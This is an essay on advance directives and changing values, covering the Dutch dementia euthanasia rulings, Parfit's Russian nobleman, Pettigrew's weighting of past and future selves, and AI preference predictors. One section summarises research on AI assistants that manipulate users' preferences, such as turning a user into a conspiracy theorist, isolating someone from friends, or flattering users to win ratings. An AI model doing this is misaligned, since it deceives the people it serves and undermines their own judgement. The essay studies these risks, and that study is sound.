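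Mrs Cornel could still value things in Jaworska's sense. She cared about keeping order among her "children" and about being with her husband, and she was ashamed when staff caught her after she had soiled another resident's room. These attachments caused much of her misery, because nobody could give her a classroom or let her husband live there. So a patient's surviving values do not always count in favour of keeping her alive.

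Arends observed Mrs Cornel for a month and consulted two independent doctors, the staff and the family. They all agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her directive had been met. One morning in April, Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her. Forty-five minutes later Mrs Cornel was still half awake, so Arends injected more and then began to inject a drug to induce a coma. Mrs Cornel half rose. Wijsbek and Nys write that her son-in-law gently laid her back, while DutchNews.nl (2020) reports that he pushed her down. Arends finished the injection. She wrote in her report that the patient had resisted physically. She later said it might have been a shock reaction, and an anaesthetist supported her view that it was a reflex.

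### The rulings

Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless the doctor meets certain conditions. Among other things, the patient must have made a voluntary and well-considered request and be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. If the patient can no longer express her will, a written request can replace a spoken one. The conditions then apply "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), and five bodies ruled on what those changes were.

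The regional committee that reviews euthanasia cases thought the two versions of the directive contradicted each other and that Arends should have been more cautious about something she could not undo. It also said she should have stopped when Mrs Cornel tried to sit up. A disciplinary board reprimanded Arends, partly because she had not even tried to discuss her plan with Mrs Cornel. Arends had told the board that she would have gone ahead even if Mrs Cornel had said no. On appeal, a second board reduced the reprimand to a warning.

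Prosecutors then charged Arends with ending a life on request or, failing that, with murder, though they asked the court not to punish her. It was the first prosecution under the 2002 euthanasia law. The District Court in The Hague cleared her in 2019. It reasoned that if Mrs Cornel had wanted euthanasia only while she could still choose the moment, her directive would have had no purpose. It also saw no point in requiring a patient without capacity to confirm her request.

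The Public Prosecution Service (2019) skipped the ordinary appeal and asked the Procurator General to put the legal questions to the Supreme Court, which could answer them without consequences for Arends. Doctors wanted an answer because their own standard had been stricter than the statute. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation*, the profession had long held that a doctor must be able to communicate with the patient to some extent. On 21 April 2020, the Supreme Court upheld the District Court's decision. It also set aside the disciplinary warning, because the board had wrongly thought that doctors could not interpret a written request (Dutch Supreme Court, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, 2020). In this kind of appeal the lower decision still applies to the parties, although DutchNews.nl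 describes the judges as tearing up the reprimand.

### What can defeat a Dutch directive

The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) requires the patient to have asked in advance for euthanasia specifically for the situation in which advanced dementia leaves her unable to express her will. Doctors may consider the circumstances as well as the wording when they interpret the request. Buijsen adds that if she has no serious physical suffering, it must be clear that she regarded advanced dementia itself as unbearable. She must also be suffering unbearably now, and her doctor should consult two independent colleagues.

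A doctor must not proceed if the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition does not match the one she described. But if she speaks against euthanasia after losing the ability to form a will on the subject, the doctor need not automatically treat this as withdrawing her request.

Suppose Pieter asked in advance for euthanasia if he ever reached a point where he no longer recognised his children and was frightened most of the time. If he doesn't recognise them but hums in the garden all day, his conditions are not met and his doctor is not allowed to act. If he is terrified all day, and refuses the needle just as he refuses baths and breakfast, his doctor may decide that the refusal does not cancel the request. The earlier Pieter makes the decision, and the later Pieter's behaviour is evidence of whether its conditions are met.

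In practice, the two are hard to separate. When Mrs Cornel said it was not bad enough yet, she was both refusing euthanasia and describing how much she was suffering. The Supreme Court also allows doctors to sedate a patient beforehand in case she behaves unpredictably. A sedated patient can no longer give the signs her doctor has to interpret, so the doctor has to look for them thoroughly before giving the sedative. Wijsbek and Nys support the ruling, but they admit that killing a conscious person who does not know what is about to happen "smacks of murder".

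Buijsen criticises the judges for relying only on parliamentary papers about twenty years old and never mentioning human rights, although the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect people who cannot freely decide to die. He also notes that the phrase "no longer capable of expressing her will", read literally, covers only a patient in a deep coma. That reading would have protected Mrs Cornel, but it would also have made directives about dementia almost useless, even though the legislators had expressly mentioned dementia.

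The ruling is much narrower than Dworkin's view. Under Dutch law, no doctor could give Margo euthanasia while she was happy, however clearly she had asked for it. Mrs Cornel was suffering, so her critical and experiential interests both favoured euthanasia. Her case therefore does little to settle whose wishes should prevail when the earlier and later selves conflict, which Wijsbek and Nys call the problem of normative authority.

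They argue that if a contented patient like Margo has refused treatment, her doctors should withhold the antibiotics, because everyone has a right to refuse treatment, though nobody has a right to make a doctor kill them. They add that experiential interests give her a reason to have pleasant days while she is alive but no reason to go on living, which is hard to believe. If a vet could cure a happy dog with a cheap pill, few people would say the dog had no interest in being alive next week. The right to refuse treatment is a better basis for their answer, but it depends on Dworkin's unproved claim that only a capable patient can take a refusal back.

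### Dutch practice and Quebec's law since 2020

After the rulings, the Dutch review committees (RTE) changed their guidance. Their *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018* allows a doctor to treat a written directive as the request the law requires once the patient can no longer express her will, whether because of dementia, a language disorder or reduced consciousness.

The change has not led to many such deaths. Buijsen counts 947 reported cases of euthanasia for dementia from 2012 to 2019, of which 14, or about 1.5 per cent, relied on a written directive. Provisional figures for 2024, cited in questions in the Dutch parliament, were 427 cases, six of them relying on a directive. Members of one party contrasted the six with the large number of people who have signed a directive. According to the RTE, dementia cases rose again in 2025, to 499. The patient still had the capacity to ask in all but seven,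 so about 1.4 per cent relied on a directive. The share is probably low partly because Dutch doctors may always refuse to perform euthanasia. Some patients may also have asked earlier than they wanted to, for fear of leaving it too late.

Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical assistance in dying since October 2024. Applicants must still have capacity, and they must already have been diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that will take it away, such as Alzheimer's disease. The diagnosis requirement partly meets Dresser's objection, because applicants have some experience of the illness and can ask their doctors what usually comes next, although they cannot experience the later stages in advance. They have to describe the symptoms that should lead to assistance in dying, and they could spare their doctors a difficult argument by adding whether they would still want to die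 if they became as cheerful as Margo.

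## Changed values without lost capacity: Parfit's Russian nobleman

A capacity test cannot decide between a person's earlier and later values when a healthy adult comes to care about different things, because the person is able to judge at both times. In Margo's case the test favors the Margo who could still decide, since dementia takes away a person's ability to judge as well as changing what they want.

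Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age, he becomes cynical and asks her to revoke the document.

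Parfit asks us to suppose that the nobleman's wife does not think he has lost the ability to make considered judgments. He contrasts the case with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment. Most of us believe that someone whose judgment is not clouded can cancel a promise made to him. Likewise, in medicine, a patient who still has capacity can withdraw an advance directive.

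Parfit thinks the wife may still feel bound by her promise. She made it to the young man she married, and her present husband may have so few psychological links to that young man that she regards him as a later self who cannot speak for the man she married. Her promise would then be like one made to someone who has since died, to help his children, from which nobody can release us.

This argument also works against the young man. Beck (1989) objects in *Parfit and the Russians* that if the young man and the landowner are different enough for the promise to survive, the young man was giving away somebody else's land. Some twenty years have passed, so his wife has changed too, and perhaps she is no longer the woman who promised. She might be the young man's widow, in which case the landowner has no wife to give the consent that the document requires. A man who loses his ideals also keeps most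 of his memories and character, so he presumably keeps some right to release her. The wife can describe how she feels in terms of separate selves, but she can't work out what to do from that description.

Many readers want the wife to refuse, and their sympathy for the peasants may explain part of this. When Parfit retold the story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the young man warned his wife against his "corrupted later self". Suppose instead that the young man firmly believes in keeping his land, fears that his convictions will weaken, and makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away. At fifty he is a socialist. Few of us would want her to keep the promise, although he bound himself in the same way. An AI meant to serve people of every political opinion needs a rule that does not depend on which of the two men we agree with.

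### The latest, the earliest and the longest-held values

People normally follow their latest values. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide what to do partly by what one wanted ten years ago. The philosopher Richard Hare, who wanted to be an engine driver when he was a small boy, imagined being offered the job at 18, when he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, and asked whether the old ambition should count at all. If the earliest values always took priority, he would have to take the job. That rule would not reliably help the peasants either, because the nobleman's earliest values came before his socialism and probably favored keeping what his family owned.

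A person's latest values are a better guide, but Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that we may sometimes give weight to earlier ones. His example is Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician. She practised when she would have liked to see her friends and worked hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study particle physics. A university offers her a place on the same day that some friends ask her to join their band. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to her earlier wishes, because the sacrifices she made as a musician won her the university place. He compares her to a young woman who considers the wishes of her dead grandmother, who gave up her own hobbies to teach her.

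The comparison supports the fairly weak conclusion that Blandine may count her old ambition but would not wrong anybody by ignoring it. After two weeks, she might also wonder whether she has really lost that ambition.

A last-minute wish may not show a change of values. Pettigrew describes two dying people who want a priest. Bill is a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed. Brenda was an atheist until she saw Michelangelo's *Pietà* and was so moved that she converted, and she was fatally injured in a car accident on her way home. Pettigrew thinks that Bill is tempted, out of fear, to act against values he still has, while Brenda's values have changed. If we follow each person's latest values, then, Brenda should get a priest but Bill should not. The landowner is like Brenda, because his new outlook has lasted and he is not in a panic.

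A rule that favors the values a person has held longest would deny Brenda her priest, since she has believed for only a few days. It also gives odd results for the nobleman. Suppose he was a socialist from 18 to 33 and has thought like a landlord ever since. If he asks his wife at 40, she should refuse, because he was a socialist for fifteen years and has been of the landlord's mind for only seven. If he asks at 50, she should agree, because the seven years have become seventeen. Under this rule, her answer should change when he turns 48, although he has not changed his mind since he was 33.

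### A weighted average of selves

Instead of picking a winner, we could let every self count. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes the most prudent life as one in which a person always acts so as to coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires as well as possible. Pettigrew turns a similar idea into a rule for making decisions. If $U_i(s)$ is how much a person's self at time $i$ values an outcome $s$, the value to use in the decision is

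$$U(s) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(s),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Someone who is unsure which outcome will follow should choose the option with the highest expected value.

Pettigrew averages the selves' values but uses only the present self's beliefs, because all the selves want true beliefs and the present self has already taken the past evidence into account. It therefore matters why the landowner changed his mind. If he turned against the gift because he had watched a neighbour's peasants lose their plots to moneylenders, he has learned a fact that might have changed the young socialist's mind too. Their values need averaging only if the landowner knows nothing relevant that the socialist didn't and just cares more about the estate.

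Suppose that the young man values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the older man values giving it away at 0 and keeping it at 8. If the young man's weight is $w$, giving wins when

$$10w > 8(1-w), \quad\text{or}\quad w > \frac{4}{9}.$$

The rule clarifies what the disagreement is about, but the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, giving wins by 5 to 4. If each outlook were weighted by the years he held it, and he lived to 75, the socialist outlook would account for 15 of the 57 years, and keeping would win by about 5.9 to 2.6.

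Pettigrew gives a self more weight the more closely it is connected to the present one. Selves may be connected because a past self made sacrifices for the present one, as Blandine's did, or because they share memories and beliefs or have similar values. Fernando, for example, can commit a tenth of his pension to charity now, but expects that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. He may give his retired self less weight because its values are so different from his own. If his retired self wanted the money for his children even more strongly, its values would differ even more from his and it would get even less weight, so a future self can't get its way simply by wanting something more intensely.

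These grounds work for someone making his own decision, but they are less useful to the nobleman's wife. Suppose he gives a weight of 0.7 to the self who is deciding and 0.3 to the other self. At 25, he scores giving at 7 and keeping at 2.4. At 50, he scores giving at 3 and keeping at 5.6. He has applied the rule correctly both times. An AI that serves him over his whole life would have to decide which self to measure the connections from, which is what we wanted to use the weights to decide.

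Equal weights would be neutral between the selves, but Pettigrew rejects them because they can make it too easy to abandon one's values. He cites research showing that police training changes what recruits value. In his example, Aneri rates police work at 3 and conservation work at 5, but if she joined the police she would come to rate police work at 10. If her present and future selves count equally and her past selves not at all, police work scores 6.5 and she should join.

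That may be acceptable for a career, but the same arithmetic applies under an oppressive government. Suppose a man can campaign against it and achieve a modest improvement, which his past, present and future selves would each rate at 5. Or he can do nothing and train himself to approve of the government, which his past and present selves would each rate at 2 and his future self at 12. With equal weights, learning to approve scores 16 and campaigning scores 15. Pettigrew finds this result intolerable, and he proposes favouring the present self's values partly to avoid it.

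### Whether the selves share a scale

The sum for the nobleman assumes that the young man's 10 and the older man's 8 are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares this to temperature, where nobody would average Celsius readings from one hemisphere with Fahrenheit readings from the other. We can measure how strongly a person wants something by the risks he would take to get it, but this gives each self his own scale and does not show how to convert one scale to the other. If we double all the older man's numbers, they still describe the same preferences, but his 8 becomes 16, and the weight the young man needs rises from 44 to 62 per cent.

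One remedy is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. In the nobleman's case, the young man would then need more than half the weight to prevail. But Pettigrew imagines a man who keeps thinking of more horrible things that could happen to him. Each one becomes the new zero of his scale and pushes everything else up, so merely imagining them makes him appear to value a lemon ice cream more. One could also ask someone who understands both selves how they compare. Pettigrew doubts that people can always empathise with their own future selves well enough for this, though he thinks a related method of comparison will work. The nobleman's wife may be a better judge than either self, because she has lived with both.

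Pettigrew also admits that his rule can give different advice about the same choice when we describe the outcomes in more detail. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. If the outcome is simply becoming her parent, all his selves rate it at 2 and not adopting at 1, so he should adopt. He then splits that outcome into one where Sophie turns out to be an introvert and one where she turns out to be an extrovert. His future selves will come to prefer whichever they expect her to be, so their ratings of the two outcomes range from 6 down to −10. With equal weights, the value of adopting falls to 0, so he should not adopt. He believes he can fix this, but it is awkward in a rule an AI might follow, because somebody would have to choose the level of detail.

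A deeper objection is that averaging treats a person's life as a series of separate selves and ignores how their views are connected. When people change their minds, they often do so in response to their earlier view. The landowner may have read everything the young socialist read, tried living by it for years, and be able to explain where he thinks it went wrong. A neighbour who had always been a landlord could not do that. The average treats the landowner's new outlook the same whether he reasoned his way to it or just grew attached to the house.

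We could give more weight to a self who can explain the change in values, but most people can tell a flattering story about how they came to think as they do. The landowner would probably say that he had grown up, whatever the real cause was.

Commitments are also hard to explain if the selves are separate parties. A marriage vow covers decades, and the person who makes it has to keep it. Beck argues that if a promise binds only the self who makes it, nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise. Much of what people value most depends on such promises, so an extrapolation that treated each self as a separate person would misrepresent what they wanted.

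### Values that people do not have yet

Pettigrew struggled for more than ten years to decide whether to adopt a child. Some of his friends had come to value time with their children above time with friends, and he knew that the same might happen to him. Becoming a parent would then be a transformative experience, as Walsh thought dementia was. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, credits the term to the philosopher L. A. Paul.

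In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that we can't imagine being the people such experiences would make us. If she is right, the young nobleman knows how much he would hate to become a landlord but not how much the landlord will mind losing the land. He can learn something by watching other people, as Pettigrew did with his friends. If he knows several former radicals who fought hard to keep their estates, he can guess that the older man's 8 should not be a 2. But this gives him no reason to share their attachment.

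Some people want to acquire values that they can't yet fully appreciate. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. He would still like to value fun a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he expects that he will if he sees more of her. An evening of jokes is worth more by the values he hopes to have than by the ones he has now.

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration. In her account, someone who takes a music class to learn to love music acts on a reason she knows she only partly grasps, and she expects to understand it better as she learns. An extrapolation can then consider which future self she has said she is trying to become, as well as her present and future ratings. Fred's hope to stop hating people is similar. The young nobleman has instead named a future self he is trying not to become.

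It seems right to give more weight to a later self whom the earlier self was working towards. Doing so does not rely on the later self's approval, which the change itself might have produced. But other later selves should get some weight too. Brenda went to the Vatican to look at art, not to find God, and many of the changes people are most grateful for were unexpected.

People also tend to expect too little change. The psychologist Jordi Quoidbach and his colleagues asked some adults how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. People of a given age generally reported more change than people ten years younger predicted. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion, because people of every age seemed to think they had more or less finished changing.

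The comparison relies on people's memories, which may exaggerate how different they used to be. Also, a forecast of no change does not prove that someone is under an illusion. Suppose a hundred people rate the importance of religion to them at 5 out of 10, and ten years later half rate it at 7 and half at 3. If nobody could tell in advance which way they would go, 5 was a sensible prediction for each of them, although they all moved by 2 points. Such a forecast is still a poor guide to what someone will want in ten years. The nobleman is unusual in expecting to change, and in Pettigrew's version he does so because he has seen too many other young socialists become bourgeois.

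### When the helper can change the person

In Parfit's story, the nobleman's wife chooses whether to keep her promise, but she does not cause his ideals to fade. An AI that talked to him every day might well affect his ideals. Governments face a milder version of this problem when they nudge citizens towards a decision. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the people nudged approve of it by their own standards. Pettigrew reports that Paul and Cass Sunstein worry that people may approve afterwards only because the decision changed their values.

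*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, which would have horrified her when she made the first request.

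In their model, a person at each step has a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes everything that affects their judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The score that the person would give to an action $a$ that takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$R_\theta(s, a, s').$$

An action can change $\theta$ as well as the world. Ordinary training methods rely on a single fixed scoring function, but here a designer has to specify whose $\theta$ to use when scoring each step.

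Carroll and colleagues illustrate the model with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, he scores that step at −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further step of the same kind at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and that Bob scores each step by the values he holds at that step. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so any AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for a class of simple cases, that if the changed person would give higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change them, however low the early scores are.

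Making the AI plan less far ahead prevents some kinds of influence, but not all. Clickbait scores well immediately but reduces the user's trust later, so in that case the short-sighted AI causes the harm.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose scores should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Rule | Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at each step | Permits influence that raises later scores, as with Bob |
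| Final | The person as they are at the end | Permits any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in old values and block growth |
| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI must leave the course of their changes as it would have been | Blocks teaching and therapy that change people, and often permits only doing nothing |
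| Myopic | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Permits quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | One state that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which state that is, and can still move the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every state the person could reach | Blocks anything that one of those states would rank below doing nothing |

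The final rule can favor manipulation, although it is appealing because people often understand an experience better when they look back on it. Suppose that Iris asks an assistant to help her see more of her friends from the choir. If the assistant arranges the visits, she will keep her present values and rate the year at 7. If it instead gradually persuades her that her friends are dull and that its own conversation is better, she will stay at home with it and contentedly rate the year at 9, although that year deserves a 1 by her original values. The final rule favors the second option because 9 is higher than 7.

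The visits score higher than manipulation under her original values, by 7 to 1. They also score higher when her original and final scores are averaged equally, by 7 to 5. But if the assistant could make the changed Iris happy enough to give a score above 13, manipulation would score higher under the average too.

Pettigrew accepts comparisons between versions of himself with different preferences when only taste is at stake. He imagines one pill that would make him love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and another that would make him hate both, the ice cream slightly less. He would rather take the first pill and eat the sorbet than take the second and eat the ice cream, even though he would prefer the ice cream after either pill. No one objects to this when the choice is about dessert, but in Iris's case the assistant replaces her attachment to her friends with something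 easier to satisfy.

Existing systems may already follow rules like these. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks come close to the real-time rule. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers come closer to the final rule, because people rate an answer after reading it. Such training can reward a chatbot for flattering its users or sounding more certain than it should.

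The initial rule seems safer because the AI gains nothing from winning a later self's approval. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, under the rule the AI should keep him one, and convert him back if he recovers. If a patient endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought, a therapy chatbot built on his values might encourage them. The rule can also push someone away from the values he started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition gets him writing, and he hates the life. The assistant should still keep him writing under the initial rule, because the rule uses the scores of the Derek who wanted to be a poet.

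Judging by the self a person would have become without the AI protects Iris, because she would have gone on liking her friends. In the nobleman's case, it would give the landowner he becomes authority over the later years just because his ideals faded without the AI's help. This rule separates changes the AI caused from those that life caused, but it doesn't show whether the latter were improvements. It also requires knowing what someone would have been like without the assistant, which is hard to discover when they have used it every day for years.

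Unambiguous desirability allows only actions that every self the person could become would consider at least as good as doing nothing. This gives a veto to selves who ought not to have one, although it looks like the most cautious rule. Suppose that Iris now rates visiting her friends at 7 and doing nothing at 4, while the manipulated Iris would rate the visits at 1 and doing nothing at 3. The assistant could produce the manipulated Iris, so her preference for doing nothing blocks the visits, even though she would never exist if the assistant behaved well. We could refuse to count selves that only manipulation would produce, but then we would have to decide what manipulation is, which the rule was meant to let us avoid.

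Carroll and colleagues point out that a boy who hates his first music lesson and loves all the later ones could have the same scores as Bob, yet the influence on him seems welcome. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether an influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either limit such systems to giving help that nobody could object to, which may be very little, or take a view on which influences are acceptable. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

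Unlike Bob, Callard's music student wanted to change. The model can express such a wish only indirectly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people score the changes themselves would be useful. Giang could then ask for help in becoming less serious, and the nobleman could ask his assistant not to encourage his attachment to the estate. But an assistant could still create the wish first. It could persuade Iris that she ought to be more self-sufficient and then, at her request, help her drop her friends. Counting only the wishes she had before she met the assistant would prevent this, but it would also stop her from asking for a change she thought of later.

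## Software that learns a person's values from records made at different times

Parfit's nobleman told his wife that he had changed his mind. Software that learns people's values from their past choices often has only those choices as evidence. A different choice may mean that a person's values have changed, or that the person was tired, distracted or undecided.

### Repeating the same moral choices

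In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested how steady people's moral choices are by asking them which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as number of dependent children, time spent waiting and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 choices and took about 22 minutes. Participants could complete up to five sessions, which were about two days apart on average.

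Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so people would not remember them. In one of the easier pairs, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second only 10, but the second did better on everything else. In one of the harder pairs, each patient did better on four features. For example, one had waited longer and had no criminal record, while the other had more children and more years to gain.

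Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, these 404 gave an answer other than their usual one between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on the harder pairs.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed about 10,000 new pairs. Two models can agree by luck, so they used a corrected score:

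$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, the score is 0.6.

Less steady people were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure; 147 people fell in the steadier half on both measures and 153 in the less steady half on both. Programs trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the less steady group. For three of the four sessions used for training, the error rate for this group also rose as the programs predicted answers further in the future. A language model trained on everyone's answers together did worse for all groups, which suggests that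 other people's answers are a poor substitute for a person's own.

### Noise, learning or a change of values

Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow a changed answer if the person has reflected and come to a new view, but ignore it if the person was tired or not paying attention. Suppose someone sees the same pair of patients ten times and chooses patient A six times and patient B four times. If the B answers are slips, a program should predict A, the majority choice. If they are the last four answers, the person has probably changed their mind, and the program should predict B. Four B answers scattered at random among ten would all come at the end only one time in 210.

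The order of the answers is therefore better evidence of change than the number of different answers. The study's evidence about timing is weak, though. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was only −0.12, so the gap between two sessions barely predicts how well their models will agree.

The researchers also argue that the changes were more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. But people with fixed values who sometimes slipped at random would also change their answers more often on those pairs. The researchers measure difficulty with a model much like Boltzmann rationality, in which people slip more often when the scores they give the two patients are close. Someone whose values never change would pick the lower-scoring patient about 5 per cent of the time if the scores differed by 3, and about 27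 per cent of the time if they differed by 1.

Even a lasting change is hard to interpret. The people with the steadiest answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got bored and stopped reading the rest. The study may also have created some of the preferences it measured, since few people have firm views about how to allocate kidneys. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which choosing something made people value it more, mostly when their preferences were initially weak.

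Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone changed, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Asking should help, but people do not always know their reasons. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the ones with the steadiest answers tended to credit more features than their choices seemed to depend on. The study lasted at most about two weeks, so it cannot show how a person's values change between the ages of 25 and 50.

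### A language model of the patient

A medical proposal would use records covering much longer periods. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped and who has been in a vegetative state for six months. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube.

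The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler had already suggested a program that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, gender and background. Critics objected that S might not think like other young women, and that a decision made on her behalf should rest on her own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore propose taking a language model trained on a large amount of general text and training it further ("fine-tuning" it) on text by or about S, such as emails, blog posts, social media, medical records and recorded conversations with her doctors. Before losing capacity, she could also have answered questionnaires or played a phone game that made her choose between, for example, a longer life and a more independent one. Her relatives' answers could fill some of the gaps.

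Her doctors and family could then use the model to estimate what S would want, how sure she would be, and how she would like others to make the decision, such as how much say her parents should have. The aim is substituted judgment, so the proposal cannot help someone like Saikewicz, who had no earlier period of capacity for the model to learn from.

### What the predictor has to beat

Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want. The usual baseline is a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites it for the claim that even close relatives rarely predict more than 68 per cent of patients' wishes correctly. Earp and colleagues put relatives' accuracy only slightly above chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. Both could be right if relatives predict better when the best treatment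 is clearer.

An accuracy figure like this means little unless we know what share of patients want the treatment. If 68 per cent of them want to be resuscitated, someone who always guesses yes will be right 68 per cent of the time without knowing anything about any individual patient.

Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of end-of-life preferences in which most patients' wishes were stable but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. Suppose a daughter knows whether her father would have accepted a ventilator last year, and she assumes his answer is the same today. If 30 per cent of patients like him have since switched, daughters like her will be right about 70 per cent of the time. Some of the mistakes researchers count may come from relatives correctly remembering what the patient used to want.

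Starke and colleagues reported the first working test of a preference predictor built with machine learning in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of information found in medical records, and a third added more about personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6 per cent. The comparison with partners is more impressive than the percentage because both predicted the wishes of the same people. But the models learned from survey answers, so the result does not show that a model could learn these preferences from years of emails.

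Earp and colleagues had not finished and formally tested their own version by April 2026, when they replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). They were encouraged by a study in which language models were given two-hour interviews with 1,052 people about their lives and predicted those people's answers to a general social survey with an accuracy of about 85 per cent. That figure is the share of answers the models got right divided by the share that people repeated when asked again two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the models got 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 per cent, right. It is therefore misleading to compare the 85 per cent with the 68 per cent for relatives. Earp and colleagues come close to doing this when they say that such accuracy would be much better than most surrogates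 achieve.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7 per cent agreement with an AI agent designed to represent people in planning their future care. The result is promising for helping people put their wishes into words, but agreement can overstate accuracy if people see a plausible answer before they have thought of their own.

No test can settle whether the model is right about S, because nobody can ask her. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with what capable people say about imagined illnesses, or with what patients say shortly before they lose capacity. Researchers can also ask patients who recover, but the illness may have changed what they want.

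### Which years of writing to use

The predictor is supposed to recover the values a patient had when she was last autonomous. For S this is fairly simple, since she was well until the morning she collapsed, and her most recent writing is probably the best guide. For someone like Margo, whose dementia came on slowly, nobody can name the last day she was autonomous. Her latest emails may be the ones the disease affected most. But they may also be the only ones she wrote with any experience of dementia, so leaving them out could discard her best-informed opinion of it.

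Earp and colleagues would respect a patient's request to leave out some of her data, such as social media posts from more than ten years ago that no longer reflect her views. This is a good rule for people who make such a request, because they choose the starting moments themselves while they still can. But most people do not complete advance directives, and those who don't are unlikely to sort through their old posts, so the designers would still need a default for which records to use.

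A fixed cut-off works poorly. A ten-year limit keeps what S wrote at 16 but discards everything a man of 80 wrote before he was 70. It would be more sensible to treat a teenager's opinion as weak evidence unless she repeated it as an adult. Suppose she wrote at 17 that she would hate to depend on a machine. If she wrote the same at 40, after watching her uncle on a ventilator, the first message adds a little to the second. If she never mentioned it again, the message may reflect only how she felt at 17.

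Text from a crisis can also be overrepresented, because people may write much more at such times. Suppose a man is severely depressed for one month in six and writes five times as much then as in an ordinary month. Half of what he writes will come from the depressed months, so a model trained on all of it would give that sixth of his life far too much weight.

Leaving out all of that text would go too far, because a passing state can produce good evidence as well as mistakes, as Joost's did. A rule that sorts text by date or diagnosis can't separate the two when they appear in the same email. Writing from a hospital bed, the man might report truthfully how much the breathing tube frightened him and, in the same message, predict wrongly that he would never enjoy anything again.

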